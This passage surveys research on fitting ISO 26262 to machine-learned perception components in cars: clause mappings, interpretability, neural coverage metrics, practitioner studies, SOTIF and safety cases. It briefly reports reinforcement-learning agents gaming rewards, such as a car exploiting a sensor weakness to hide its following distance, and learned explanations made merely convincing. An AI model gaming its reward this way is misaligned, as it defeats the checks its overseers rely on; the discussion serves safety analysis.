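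| 8.4.2 | A description of the unit's design in words and in informal, semi-formal or formal notation | Yes. Developers already use words, layer diagrams and formulas for the loss | No change, though standard notations may not exist yet |
| 8.4.4 | Ten design principles for source code, such as initialised variables and no recursion | No. The principles suit languages like C | No replacement. They called this a gap |
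| 8.4.5 | Verification of the unit by eight methods, from walk-through to formal proof | Partly. Manual review needs a model that people can understand | Interpretable models, searches for inputs that fail, and checks of formal properties |
| 9.4.3 | Five kinds of unit test: requirements-based, interface, fault injection, resource usage and back-to-back | Mostly. Requirements-based tests reach only as far as the partial specification, and back-to-back tests don't apply | Inject faults by altering weights |
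| 9.4.4 | Test cases derived from requirements, groups of equivalent inputs, boundary values and guesses about likely errors | Yes, given a partial specification | Use the same methods to write requirements for the whole data set |
| 9.4.5 | Measurement of how much of the code the tests exercise | Not directly, because the metrics refer to statements and branches | Similar metrics for trained models. Any extra test cases must meet the data set requirements |
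| 9.4.6 | A test environment as close as possible to the real one, with an analysis of any differences | Yes, and it matters more than for programmed software | Check whether the model has overfitted to its training environment |

*Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification methods for machine learning, also identified inspection (8.4.5) and code coverage (9.4.5) as practices that need special treatment. It cited a precedent in ISO 26262's partial exemption for model-based development, where a tool generates the code from a graphical model. Johannessen explains that developers can drop the requirements on generated units if they can trust the tool. The precedent is limited because a code generator works from a model that engineers designed and can check, whereas a training algorithm works from examples, so trust in the algorithm doesn't extend to the trained component.

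*Bridging the Gap between ISO 26262 and Machine Learning* (Serna, Diemert and colleagues, 2020) surveys the machine learning literature for techniques that could help meet the standard's requirements, and maps them to the phases of the V model.

In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki ruled out back-to-back testing for learned components without giving a reason, and that verdict looks too strict. A back-to-back test runs a model and the software made from it on the same inputs and compares the outputs. Developers often train a network with high-precision arithmetic and then convert it into a smaller, less precise version for the chip in the car. Running both versions on the same images is a back-to-back test, and it can find errors that the conversion introduced.

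### Rules for source code and the proposal to state their intent

The ten design principles in clause 8.4.4 fail most clearly for learned components, and Johannessen gives the reasons behind them. A function with a single exit is easier to follow. Recursion makes code harder to verify. An uninitialised variable can hold an unsafe value, and objects created at run time can leak memory. Some of these reasons concern clarity, which also matters for a trained model even though the rules don't apply to it.

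In 2017, Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard describe techniques by their intent and maturity and leave out the details. For example, the rule against reusing variable names exists to prevent confusion that could hide a bug. The standard could instead require "accepted clarity increasing techniques" and let developers choose ones that suit their technology. They added that the bias of Part 6's tables towards languages like C and Java makes it hard to accept software in other mature styles, such as functional and logic programming.

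Part 6 already did some of this. Clause 8.4.4 lists eight properties that the design principles should achieve, including simplicity, readability, robustness and testability. Developers could also justify methods from outside the tables, which, according to a note in the standard, imply no bias against such methods. Under the proposal, developers would therefore not have had to explain why they had skipped rules about variable names, but they would still have had to show that their own techniques served the same purpose.

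Deciding which machine learning techniques count as "accepted" would have been difficult. In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki wrote that most best practices in the field had not yet reached consensus, and they offered no design principles for trained models to replace the ten in Part 6. An assessor can use a tool to check code for recursion, but whether a network is clear enough is a matter of opinion unless the profession has agreed on a test.

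They also assigned three of the eight properties to fault prevention and the other five to interpretability, and concluded that interpretability was the main research problem for this clause. This division is too neat, because robustness and testability depend less on interpretability than readability does. Engineers don't need to understand a network to add noise to an image and see whether the answer changes.

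Parasoft's table shows that the second edition of Part 6 still lists the ten principles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) still describes that edition as the functional safety baseline for production vehicles.

### Reviewing a model that nobody can read

Salay and Czarnecki's second obstacle is non-interpretability (O2), which the 2017 paper called non-transparency. It affects clause 8.4.5 most, since reviewers can't inspect or walk through something they can't follow. It also affects automated analysis, because engineers may need to understand the implementation to interpret the results.

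Interpretability could partly make up for a missing specification. Someone who could follow how a pedestrian detector reaches its decisions would notice faulty logic without a written definition of a pedestrian, because people already know how to recognise other people. Most neural networks, however, lack both a specification and interpretability.

Researchers have tried two main remedies. One is to use a transparent model, such as a small decision tree, though even these become hard to read when they have many inputs. The other is to explain an opaque model afterwards, either as a whole or one prediction at a time, for instance with a heat map of the pixels that influenced the answer. For single predictions, Salay and Czarnecki accepted only introspective explanations as safety evidence. These describe how the model actually reached its answer. They did not accept justifications, which describe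 how a person might have defended the answer and which a system can learn to make convincing.

The new requirement for this obstacle, MLMS1, is that developers choose the most interpretable type of model that is still expressive enough to implement the function correctly. A team that uses a less interpretable model than necessary has to justify this in the safety case. MLMS1 is hard to apply when no available model implements the function correctly. If an interpretable model misses 5 percent of pedestrians and a deep network misses 2 percent, MLMS1 doesn't determine whether the extra accuracy justifies the loss of interpretability.

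Under MLMS2, the type of model used should have parts of the partial specification built in, unless this conflicts with MLMS1. One example is a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image and therefore suits the requirement that a pedestrian still be recognized when shifted within the image. But convolutional networks are also hard to interpret, so even this example can easily conflict with MLMS1.

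MLFS1 requires an analysis to show that all the features a model uses are "causally related" to its output. The average brightness of an image, for instance, is not an acceptable feature for a pedestrian detector, even if it correlates strongly with pedestrians in the data. The wording is slightly off, because any feature that a model uses has a causal effect on its output. The feature should instead have a causal connection to the presence of a pedestrian. To check this, Salay and Czarnecki suggested using LIME, which estimates how much each feature contributed to one prediction, and having an expert judge whether those features were relevant. This can expose a bad feature, but it can't establish that *all* features are sound, as MLFS1 requires, because a deep network forms its own features during training and LIME explains only one prediction at a time.

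Clause 8.4.5 also includes formal verification, a mathematical proof that the software has some property. For a learned component, the property would come from the partial specification. Salay and Czarnecki cited Reluplex, a 2017 solver that checks properties of neural networks, and "falsification", an efficient search for inputs that produce wrong outputs. Reluplex could handle networks with a few hundred neurons. Newer solvers handle much larger ones and are often used to prove that no small change to a particular image alters the network's answer. Such proofs are valuable, but they don't establish that the original answer was right. Proving that would require a formal statement of which images show a pedestrian, which a faster solver doesn't provide.

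### The impact score

To compare the two obstacles, Salay and Czarnecki calculated how much of Part 6's verification and testing would survive each of them. The score for an ASIL is the weight of the methods that developers can still use, divided by the weight of all the methods. With $k$ methods, it is

$$S_a = \frac{u_1 w_{1,a} + \dots + u_k w_{k,a}}{w_{1,a} + \dots + w_{k,a}}$$

The weight $w_{i,a}$ is 2 if method $i$ is highly recommended at ASIL $a$, 1 if it is recommended, and 0 if there is no recommendation. The factor $u_i$ is 1 if developers can still use the method under the condition in question and 0 if they can't. The published figures are averages over the four ASILs:

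| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but no interpretable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, developers lose about half of each kind of method, by weight. If the component isn't interpretable, they lose three quarters of the verification methods but hardly any testing methods, because testers don't need to look inside the component. The scores barely differ between ASILs, with standard deviations of 0.03 or less.

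The only method table in the report's Appendix A is the one on error handling, shown earlier. It contains no verification or testing methods, so it can't reproduce any of the four results, but it is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a project can afford only one version of a component, which rules out independent parallel redundancy. At ASIL D the four methods have weights of 1, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 6. Without redundancy, 4 remain:

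$$S_D = \frac{1 + 2 + 0 + 1}{1 + 2 + 2 + 1} = \frac{4}{6} \approx 0.67$$

At ASIL C the weights are 1, 2, 1 and 1, and the score is 4/5, or 0.80. At ASIL A and B the standard makes no recommendation on redundancy, so losing it does not lower the score, which is 1. The average is about 0.87.

The scores depend on the factors $u_i$, but the report doesn't list which methods got a 1 and which a 0. The score of 0.26 is the most doubtful, because it can be that low only if Salay and Czarnecki assumed that most formal and static analysis fails along with manual review when nobody can interpret the model. But in discussing clause 8.4.5, they cite tools that search and check neural networks, and they describe semantic code analysis, which translates software into an equivalent form that analysis tools can handle, as "not reliant on interpretability".

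Parasoft's degrees allow a rough check for the unit-level verification methods. The score is 0.75 if only walk-through and inspection fail, and 0.47 if control-flow and data-flow analysis fail as well. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the published 0.26, because they leave out the architectural methods and use the second edition. For that edition, I counted static analysis by abstract interpretation in place of semantic code analysis and ignored pair programming, which is newly listed. Still, the gap is large enough to show that the published score depends more on a judgement about automated analysis than on a property of the standard.

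The weights are also a judgement, since ISO 26262 gives no basis for counting a highly recommended method as exactly twice a recommended one. The formula also adds up methods as if each contributed separately, although most of the tables list alternatives from which developers choose a suitable combination. The effect of losing half the methods in a table depends on how effective the remaining methods are and how many faults the missing ones would have found.

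A perception network usually has neither a complete specification nor an interpretable implementation, and the report gives no score for that combination. If a method counts as usable only when neither problem rules it out, the published figures imply that verification would score between 0 and 0.26, and testing between 0.49 and 0.52. These ranges don't account for methods that fail for lack of source code. Statement coverage, for example, would fail even if the network were interpretable.

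### Why every failed test is serious

Most of the test methods in Clause 9.4.3 work for learned components, but the clause is still difficult to meet because the tests have to demonstrate, among other things, "the specified functionality". Salay and Czarnecki concluded that at every ASIL, each failure on the test set is serious and needs careful assessment.

They explained this by comparing software with hardware. Engineers can't eliminate random hardware failures, so a very low failure rate is acceptable. When a programmed component gives a wrong answer to a known input, the cause is a bug, and developers can find and fix it. Developers may still miss bugs that only untested inputs would reveal, but they have no reason to leave a known bug in place.

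A trained model almost always fails some of its tests. The pedestrian detector described earlier, with 100 errors in 10,000 images, would leave its developers with 100 serious failures and no faulty line of code to correct. They could add the failed images to the training data and retrain, but those images would then no longer provide independent evidence, and the new model might fail on images the old one got right.

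The report doesn't fully resolve this. In another passage, Salay and Czarnecki base the maximum acceptable error rate on the safety requirements and their ASIL, and rely on the architecture to reduce any excess. But ASILs don't specify error rates, so developers would have to derive the number themselves. The two passages are consistent only if "serious" means that someone must investigate each failure and show that the system can tolerate it. If it means that every failure must be eliminated, hardly any learned component could pass.

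A detector can pass a test for the wrong reason, for example by reporting a pedestrian because it recognises the zebra crossing. Salay and Czarnecki classed this as a form of unintended functionality, and their requirement MLTE1 calls for an analysis of why each test passed or failed. With thousands of test images, developers would have to automate most of that analysis. Salay and Czarnecki suggested that the component could report its own reasoning, but by their own standard its account would be evidence only if it were introspective and not a learned justification.

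### Structural coverage for neural networks

Clause 9.4.5 requires developers to measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests exercise. Statement coverage is the share of statements that run in at least one test. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur in at least one test. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a car brakes when an obstacle is both close and in its path, the tests must include two cases where only the distance differs and the braking decision changes as a result.

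These metrics work for decision trees, which have branches, but are almost useless for a typical neural network. The network's program performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single image can execute nearly all the code.

Salay and Czarnecki pointed to two new substitutes. Neuron coverage, introduced in 2017 with a testing tool called DeepXplore, treats neurons somewhat like statements. For a set of tests $T$ and a network with neurons $N$, it is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

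$$NC(T) = \frac{\left|\{\, n \in N : v_n(x) > 0 \text{ for some } x \in T \,\}\right|}{|N|}$$

Here $v_n(x)$ is the value of neuron $n$ for input $x$. The other substitute, from *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), adapts MC/DC. One version, sign-sign coverage, uses pairs of tests in which switching one neuron on or off, with the rest of its layer unchanged, switches a neuron in the next layer. The paper proved that neuron coverage is the weaker criterion.

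Later experiments gave little support to either. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cited experiments in which 25 random inputs brought neuron coverage close to 100 percent, and its own tests found unusual behaviour that appeared only after coverage was complete.

A metric that is easy to satisfy can still be useful if higher coverage goes with finding more faults. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tested this with adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. For five structural metrics, it found no meaningful positive correlation between a test set's coverage and its share of adversarial inputs. A smaller experiment measured sign-sign coverage on 200 test sets of 1,000 images each and found a correlation of −0.54, so test sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage. This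 experiment used one network, one set of images and one attack method, so the exact figure may not hold for others.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared coverage with fault counts in 210 configurations, which combined six pairings of models and data sets, seven coverage criteria and five test set sizes. It concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection.

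Coverage may still help developers find unusual defects. Earlier work by Yan and colleagues found that coverage-driven test generation uncovers fewer defects than gradient-based methods, which calculate how to change an image to increase the model's error. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) re-examined this work and found that retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had uncovered. The two approaches seem to find different weaknesses. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compared several metrics, including a version of MC/DC, and suggested that a nuanced view of coverage can help developers understand and debug a network. This is a more modest use than in clause 9.4.5, where coverage is meant to show that the tests are complete.

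Xie (2022) tried to build a better metric in *NPC*, arguing that existing criteria are hard to interpret because nobody knows how they relate to a network's decisions. *NPC* reconstructs the network's decision structure and measures how many paths through it the tests follow.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raised an objection to neuron coverage that would also apply to improved metrics. High neuron coverage implies that the tests exercised many of the features the model learned in training. If the training data contained no wheelchair users, the model may have learned no feature for them, and a test set without wheelchair users could still reach full coverage. Code coverage also can't reveal a function the programmers forgot to write, but Part 6 relies on the specification to expose such omissions.

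Clause 9.4.5 allows developers to give a rationale when structural coverage is insufficient. For a neural network, that rationale would have to be based mainly on how well the test data cover the situations the car will meet. Salay and Czarnecki had already made this a separate requirement by adding "adequate coverage of the input domain" to clause 6.4.8.

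## How practitioners judged the clause mapping

Salay and colleagues reached their verdicts on Part 6 by analysing its text. SMILE, a Swedish research project, put some of those verdicts to people who work with ISO 26262. Its partners were the research institute RISE, Volvo Cars, the truck maker AB Volvo and two engineering companies, QRTech and Semcon. In one study, SMILE researchers asked two experts about individual methods. In a larger one, they collected opinions on machine learning and safety in general, and reached a much harsher conclusion about the standard.

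### Two experts and seven methods

Henriksson and colleagues looked only at methods that ISO 26262 highly recommends at ASIL D, which are 27 of the 34 methods for software units. Salay and colleagues had judged that seven of the 27 needed adapting for learned components. Henriksson and colleagues sent the list, with Salay and colleagues' comments attached, to two functional safety experts. Both wrote answers within two weeks and then gave separate interviews, one of 48 minutes and one of 30. Their advice on the seven methods was this:

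| Method | Adaptation for a learned component |
|---|---|
| Semi-formal notations | Use them for the training phase |
| Inspection | Inspect the training tools and the architecture design |
| Semi-formal verification | Apply it to the training phase |
| Static code analysis | "Covered with current tooling" |
| Back-to-back comparison test | Add requirements on test cases and sensitivity |
| Branch coverage | "Covered with current tooling" |
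| MC/DC | "Covered with current tooling" |

The advice on notations, inspection and semi-formal verification applies these methods to the process that produces the network instead of the trained network itself. Henriksson and colleagues recommended more generally that the standard place requirements on training and architecture design, and that engineers stop trying to understand the connections inside a network. This approach suits ISO 26262, which already relies on rigorous development, and it gives reviewers something they can read. But a carefully run training process can still produce a detector that misses pedestrians. A few months later, Salay and Czarnecki took a different view and asked developers to choose the most interpretable model that could do the job.

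Another shared recommendation was that a slight change to the input should not make the output jump, and the experts considered fault injection very important for checking this. Salay and colleagues had used that term for damage to a network's links or weights, but here it seems to include disturbed inputs. A network that estimates distance could stay within a limit on jumps for every input, but a yes-or-no detector can't, because its answer has to flip at some point as a pedestrian gradually fades out of an image. Developers would need to specify where the answer must stay stable.

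The experts also wanted more careful test design, including ways to detect when a model is uncertain or has received an input unlike its training data. They kept back-to-back testing, which Salay and Czarnecki ruled out that August.

Two practitioners are too few to represent their profession, and both saw Salay and colleagues' comments before answering. The study also reports no judgments on the methods that Salay and colleagues had found inapplicable, such as most of the rules for source code, so it does not test their figure of 40 percent.

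### Coverage that tools can measure but that proves little

The table's entry for branch coverage is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same paper, where Henriksson and colleagues call full branch coverage of a neural network "irrelevant" and say that the network's sensitivity to disturbances matters instead. The same reasoning applies to MC/DC.

Both statements can be true if "covered" means only that existing tools can produce the number. But the tools measure only the program that runs the network, and almost any set of images gets a high score on that. Static code analysis can likewise find a memory error in the program, but not a failure to learn what a pedestrian looks like. Henriksson and colleagues don't explain these entries. A company that accepted them as written could mark three of the seven methods as done without having examined anything the network had learned.

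### Six workshops and 64 papers

The larger SMILE study, *Safely Entering the Deep*, combined six workshops with a literature review and a survey. At the workshops, engineers from the partner companies discussed a camera system that detects animals. The system must not miss an animal, but it also must not make the car brake when there is none, because the car behind might hit it. The truck and car makers also wondered whether images taken from the height of a car could be used to train a system for a truck.

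The participants had four questions about ISO 26262 that they could not answer:

- Is a neural network a software unit or a larger component? (Part 6 has separate method tables for units and for architecture.)
- Can developers treat misclassifications as hardware failures and use the standard's numerical targets for those?
- What would complete test coverage mean for a network, and how much is enough?
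- Which measures of accuracy belong in the requirements?

The standard's hardware targets are for random failures, such as a chip that wears out. A network with fixed weights will normally give the same wrong answer whenever it receives the same image, so its errors behave more like software bugs. Using the hardware targets is still attractive because it would give a learned component's error rate a place in the standard.

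For the literature review, the researchers started with 14 papers and followed references and citations until they had 64. Twenty-nine were from 2002 to 2007 and mostly about neural networks in flight controllers. Another 25, from 2013 to 2016, were mostly about cars. The researchers therefore advised the car industry to learn from aerospace, where engineers had already tried to fit neural networks into a strict software standard.

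None of the solutions in the 64 papers addressed specifying requirements, which the researchers described as a research gap. Their selection rules may have helped to create this gap, because they excluded papers that dealt with requirements engineering but not with safety analysis, verification or validation.

### What 49 practitioners thought

The survey ran in July and August 2017. The researchers invited SMILE's wider network and advertised in LinkedIn groups on safety-critical systems. Of the 49 people who answered, only 20 worked mainly in the car industry, while 14 worked in aerospace and the rest in fields such as railways and the process industry. Seventeen were system architects, ten were product developers and seven were managers. Thirty-eight worked in Europe. Nobody claimed to be an expert in machine learning, and eight reported no knowledge of it.

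Twenty-nine respondents expected safety-critical machine learning to be important to their organisation, but only ten thought their organisation was well prepared to verify and validate it. Respondents then rated challenges by importance and solutions by promise, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). For each item, between 7 and 13 people gave no rating.

| | Median | Most common rating |
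|---|---|---|
| **Challenges** | | |
| Robustness to bad inputs and difficult conditions | 5 | 5 |
| Size of the input space | 4 | 5 |
| Combining learned and conventional components | 4 | 5 |
| Transparency | 4 | 5 |
| Specifying requirements | 4 | 5 |
| Specifying tests | 4 | 5 |
| Adversarial attacks | 4 | 4 |
| **Solutions** | | |
| Simulated test cases | 4 | 5 |
| Formal methods | 4 | 4 |
| Control theory | 4 | 4 |
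| Process guidelines | 4 | 3 |
| Probabilistic methods | 3 | 3 |

Robustness clearly ranked highest among the challenges, and 29 of the 42 people who rated it called it extremely important. The next five challenges have the same median and most common rating, so they cannot be ranked from these figures. Among the solutions, 30 of 41 people found simulated test cases moderately or extremely promising. Probabilistic methods ranked last, although Spanfelner and colleagues had proposed a statistical remedy in 2012 and the reviewed papers often used such methods.

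The respondents' backgrounds probably affected the ranking. People who knew more about machine learning tended to rate transparency as more important (a rank correlation of 0.61), so a group with more machine learning specialists might have ranked it closer to robustness. The researchers also asked for comments on their finding that solutions in the literature addressed transparency most often, followed by the size of the input space. Of the 16 people who replied, eight had expected something else and seven agreed.

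### Does ISO 26262 "contravene" neural networks?

According to the abstract, the workshops confirmed that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). The survey can't support this claim because none of its reported questions mentioned ISO 26262, most respondents worked outside the car industry, and the survey closed the month before Salay and colleagues' analysis came out.

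The remaining evidence comes from the workshops and the earlier literature. The four questions show that engineers didn't know how to apply ISO 26262 to a neural network, but not that the standard conflicts with using one. The clearest conflicts in the article are over source code review and structural coverage, for which the researchers cited Salay and colleagues. The workshop participants came from the project's own partners, so the workshops were not a neutral test. The article's conclusion is more careful than its abstract, and states only that "certain process requirements" conflict with machine learning, especially in verification and validation.

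The SMILE researchers nevertheless expected that closing the gap would take new standards rather than incremental updates. Henriksson and colleagues had suggested adaptations to ISO 26262 that same year, and two of them, Borg and Englund, also worked on the larger study. The two positions are compatible if the adaptations are necessary but not sufficient. The interviews can't settle that, because the two experts advised on how to adapt the methods, not on whether adapting them would be enough. ISO had just published its first SOTIF document when *Safely Entering the Deep* appeared online on 31 January 2019, but the researchers had not known its contents when they wrote the paper.

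SMILE's later work did not return to amending Part 6. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a simulator. They followed the SOTIF process and the University of York's AMLAS guidance, which calls for 34 pieces of evidence. The safety case was large even though they had kept the system's operating conditions to a minimum. They also found evaluating object detectors so unintuitive that a project team needs training in it.

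### What later interviewees said

Perception developers have since described the limits of ISO 26262. *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, by Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, extends their earlier report on group interviews with 19 people from five companies, held between December 2021 and April 2022. One participant complained that ISO 26262 doesn't allow for statistical requirements and that under it a product must "be correct always", which even ordinary electronics can't achieve. The complaint is fair for software, but not for hardware. At least one participant called the standard insufficient for systems that use machine learning.

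The same interviews show that parts of the standard still work. One participant's company performs the ISO 26262 hazard analysis for the whole vehicle and gives the resulting safety requirements to its suppliers. Another starts from safety goals and looks for functions that could violate them. Habibullah and colleagues found that developers can break requirements down in the traditional way up to a point, but that this becomes particularly difficult at the learned components. These findings are more consistent with Salay and colleagues' mapping, which found most of the problems in Part 6, than with a rejection of the whole standard.

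Later interviews identified problems that the clause mapping hardly covered. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten engineers at a car maker about test data that duplicate or closely resemble the training data, which makes a model look better than it is. The engineers usually noticed such leakage through suspicious results rather than dedicated tools, and they relied mostly on experience to prevent it. Careful test design of the kind Henriksson and colleagues recommended is of little use if the test images have leaked into training. Saeeda and Abraham found that safety evidence goes out of date as companies update their models and as the standards change. One of their interviewees added that risk analysis scores also change with the tools and methods used.

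For their master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed 18 people about ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 document on artificial intelligence. Some knew it, but the interviews revealed no formal application of it in their organisations. Participants also found the V model hard to combine with agile development, in which teams work in short cycles and release software often.

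These studies agree, but they are not independent enough to confirm one another strongly. Borg co-wrote both SMILE papers and both reports on the 19 participants. Researchers or students from Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg took part in all the later interview studies, and 11 of the thesis's 18 interviewees worked in Sweden. Carmakers in other countries, or assessors who decide whether a product complies, might give different answers.

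Some of the complaints also have little to do with machine learning. One industry researcher told Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld that it makes no sense to analyse a software architecture by listing every way it can fail, because software usually has "millions of failure modes". The same researcher said of following the standard, "Nobody does that, even though everybody claims here, we are ISO 26262 compliant." If that is even partly true, programmed components don't fully meet Part 6 in practice either. None of these studies compared learned and programmed components clause by clause, so we can't tell from them how much of the poor fit is due to learning.

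## How the papers described hazards that arise without a fault

The clause-by-clause work on Part 6 depended on the assumption that ISO 26262 covers a learned component's mistakes, which is not obvious. A pedestrian detector could miss a man in a dark coat one evening even though the labels were correct, the code had no bugs, the camera worked and training went as planned. ISO 26262 covers this miss only if it is a malfunction, while SOTIF covers it if it is a functional insufficiency.

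Whether a hazard is attributed to a malfunction or an insufficiency affects what the team does next. For a malfunction, engineers look for the fault that caused it, and Part 6 of ISO 26262 sets how rigorously they should have worked to prevent that fault. For an insufficiency, they look for the circumstances that expose it, improve the design or restrict the system's use, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

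ISO 26262 defines a failure as the end of an element's ability to perform a function as required, which leaves unclear whether this miss is a failure. The detector never had the ability to recognise this man, so it hasn't lost that ability. If the requirement was to detect every pedestrian, the detector has violated it since its release, but if one miss in a thousand was allowed, the detector may be working as specified.

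### Fault, failure or limitation

Salay and colleagues concluded that ISO 26262's existing failure analysis applies unchanged to learned components. They distinguished faults, which are causes, from failure modes, which are the ways a component can go wrong. Learned components have their own kinds of faults, such as flaws in the network layout, learning algorithm or training set. But these faults can only raise the error rate, so that the component gives a wrong output for some input, which is how most software fails. Salay and colleagues asked only that the standard also require fault-finding tools made for machine learning, such as one that traces misclassifications back to bad training data.

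This does not explain the man in the dark coat. If a fault raises the error rate, some errors already occurred without one. Salay and colleagues held that every training set is incomplete, so if incompleteness counted as a fault, every learned component would be faulty from the start, and the word "fault" would no longer distinguish a badly made detector from a good one.

Salay and colleagues applied the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a component learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. A car rewarded for arriving early may break traffic laws, and one penalised for driving too close to others may learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register the distance. They traced such behaviour to faults in the reward function and concluded that ISO 26262 covers it. That is reasonable if the reward function counts as part of the specification, since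 ISO 26262 treats an incorrect specification as a source of failure. A code review might still find nothing wrong, because the function computes what its writers intended.

Later papers mostly placed these hazards outside ISO 26262. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) classifies a detector's failure to notice an object as a limitation under SOTIF, not ISO 26262. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2019) also says that ISO 26262 cannot account for a component's inability to comprehend its surroundings, but it still calls the results "faults".

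The 2019 SOTIF document contains the best argument for treating a network's failure to detect a person as a SOTIF matter. ISO defined intended behaviour there as what the developer considers nominal and fault-free, including the limits inherent in the technology. Under that definition, a trained network's ordinary error rate is part of its intended behaviour. But the developer decides what counts as nominal, and could also describe the results of sloppy labelling as an inherent limit.

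A system can miss a pedestrian because of wrong labels, which careful work would have prevented, or because of a limit that no team could have removed, and the output doesn't show which. ISO similarly noted that SOTIF hazards and malfunctions can have identical effects at the vehicle level, so engineers can identify both in much the same way. The dispute therefore matters less for finding hazards than for deciding what evidence developers must provide afterwards.

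### Drivers who trust the car too much

Salay and colleagues found one kind of hazard that didn't fit ISO 26262. Drivers may come to believe that an assistance system is smarter than it is, and stop monitoring the steering. The standard already required carmakers to mitigate reasonably foreseeable misuse, but Salay and colleagues thought it too simple to treat the problem as misuse. Drivers who leave more of the work to the car also lose skill, and may then respond badly when they are needed, even though nobody has misused anything.

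They therefore recommended widening the definition of "hazard" to include harm from complex interactions between people and the vehicle that are not due to a malfunction. They wanted the methods for finding such hazards to draw on research into driver assistance and human-robot interaction, including work on how a robot's style of behaviour affects people's trust in it.

Gauerhof's (2024) dissertation on pedestrian detection, *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, describes an accident that combined a perception error with too much trust in the system. Tesla's Autopilot misclassified a crossing truck with a white tarpaulin. The driver was not steering, the car hit the truck, and the driver died. Tesla had developed Autopilot as an assistance system, but many users relied on it as if it could drive by itself.

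The 2019 SOTIF document incorporated much of this. It mentions both driver inattention and overconfidence in the system as sources of misuse. Loss of skill is harder to classify as misuse, because a driver who is attentive but out of practice is using the system as intended. However, the document requires developers to consider whether the people involved can still prevent the harm, so lost skill can count against a system that reaches its limits. Lost skill does not seem to count if the same driver has an accident with the assistance switched off.

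ISO covered hazards that arise without a fault by adding the SOTIF document, without changing ISO 26262's definition of a hazard. The SOTIF document takes its basic vocabulary from ISO 26262, and one of its notes describes a hazard as "caused by malfunctioning behaviour", although the document is about harm that occurs without malfunctions.

### A safety case built on residual risk

In their 2017 paper, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann began with the insufficiencies. They accepted that compliance with ISO 26262 remains necessary for dealing with hardware failures and systematic faults, but thought the standard transfers badly to machine learning in an "open context", where engineers cannot fully define the surroundings in advance. The SOTIF work then under way focused mainly on driver assistance. They therefore proposed to argue safety from first principles, in a safety case that would include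 compliance with a standard as only one part. They drew the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which each claim, called a goal, is supported by sub-goals and ultimately by evidence.

Their example is a neural network that detects objects in camera images for a self-driving car's collision avoidance system. The developers train it before release, and it does not keep learning on the road. The top goal, G1, is that the residual risk from functional insufficiencies in this detector is acceptable. G1 presupposes that some insufficiencies will remain and concerns the risk they pose, whereas Part 6 concerns how rigorously the developers worked.

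Judging G1 requires knowing what the detector has to do, which depends on the rest of the car. In the paper's template for this requirement, the network must locate people from a distance $X_1$ with a lateral accuracy $X_2$, a false negative rate $X_3$ (missed people) and a false positive rate $X_4$ (detections where no one is present). These values can depend on the car's speed or the time left before a collision. The sensor's range and resolution limit $X_1$ and $X_2$, as does the width of the smallest relevant object, such as an infant's legs. Developers can adjust $X_3$ and $X_4$ by training the network or combining it with other sensors.

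A short calculation, which is not in the paper, illustrates why the distance can't be a constant. A car travelling at speed $v$, which takes a time $t$ to react and then brakes with deceleration $a$, needs

$$X_1 \;\ge\; vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs about 8.5 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 19 metres from 50 km/h. The paper mentions the assumption that the car can still react when it detects a person only 10 metres ahead. In this example, that assumption holds at 30 km/h but not at 50 km/h, and a more accurate network would not help.

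The tolerable miss rate also depends on the rest of the car. If the network misses one person in 100, a radar channel also misses one in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person only once in 10,000. If they tend to miss the same people, the pair may be hardly better than the network alone.

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann wrote such dependencies down as assumptions. A1 concerns the surroundings, including which objects occur and how often. A2 concerns the inputs, for example that the camera's resolution is high enough to detect people at 100 metres. A3 is that the chosen kind of network can meet the requirements, given the right settings and training data. Engineers can check A2 on a test track, but A3 is harder to support because the only convincing way to show that a kind of network can reach a certain miss rate is to build one that does.

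Below G1, the argument goes through the causes of insufficiencies, with one sub-goal for each:

| Sub-goal | Cause behind it |
|---|---|
| G2: The environment is well defined and the training data reflect it | The data stand in for a specification, and critical situations may be too rare or dangerous to collect |
| G3: The function withstands distributional shift | The world changes. Drivers, for instance, adjust their behaviour around automated cars |
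| G4: The function behaves uniformly across critical classes of situations | The network has given weight to the wrong features. Adversarial examples, which look unchanged to a person but get a different answer, can reveal this |
| G5: The function withstands differences between the training and execution platforms | The car's image filters or buffers differ from those used in training, or the training software has defects |
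| G6: The function withstands changes to the system around it | A new lens or camera height upsets a dependence that nobody had noticed |

G5, a defect in a training library, fits poorly with the paper's aim of isolating harm that arises without faults. Such a defect is an ordinary systematic fault, which ISO 26262 already covers, yet the paper lists it among the causes of functional insufficiencies.

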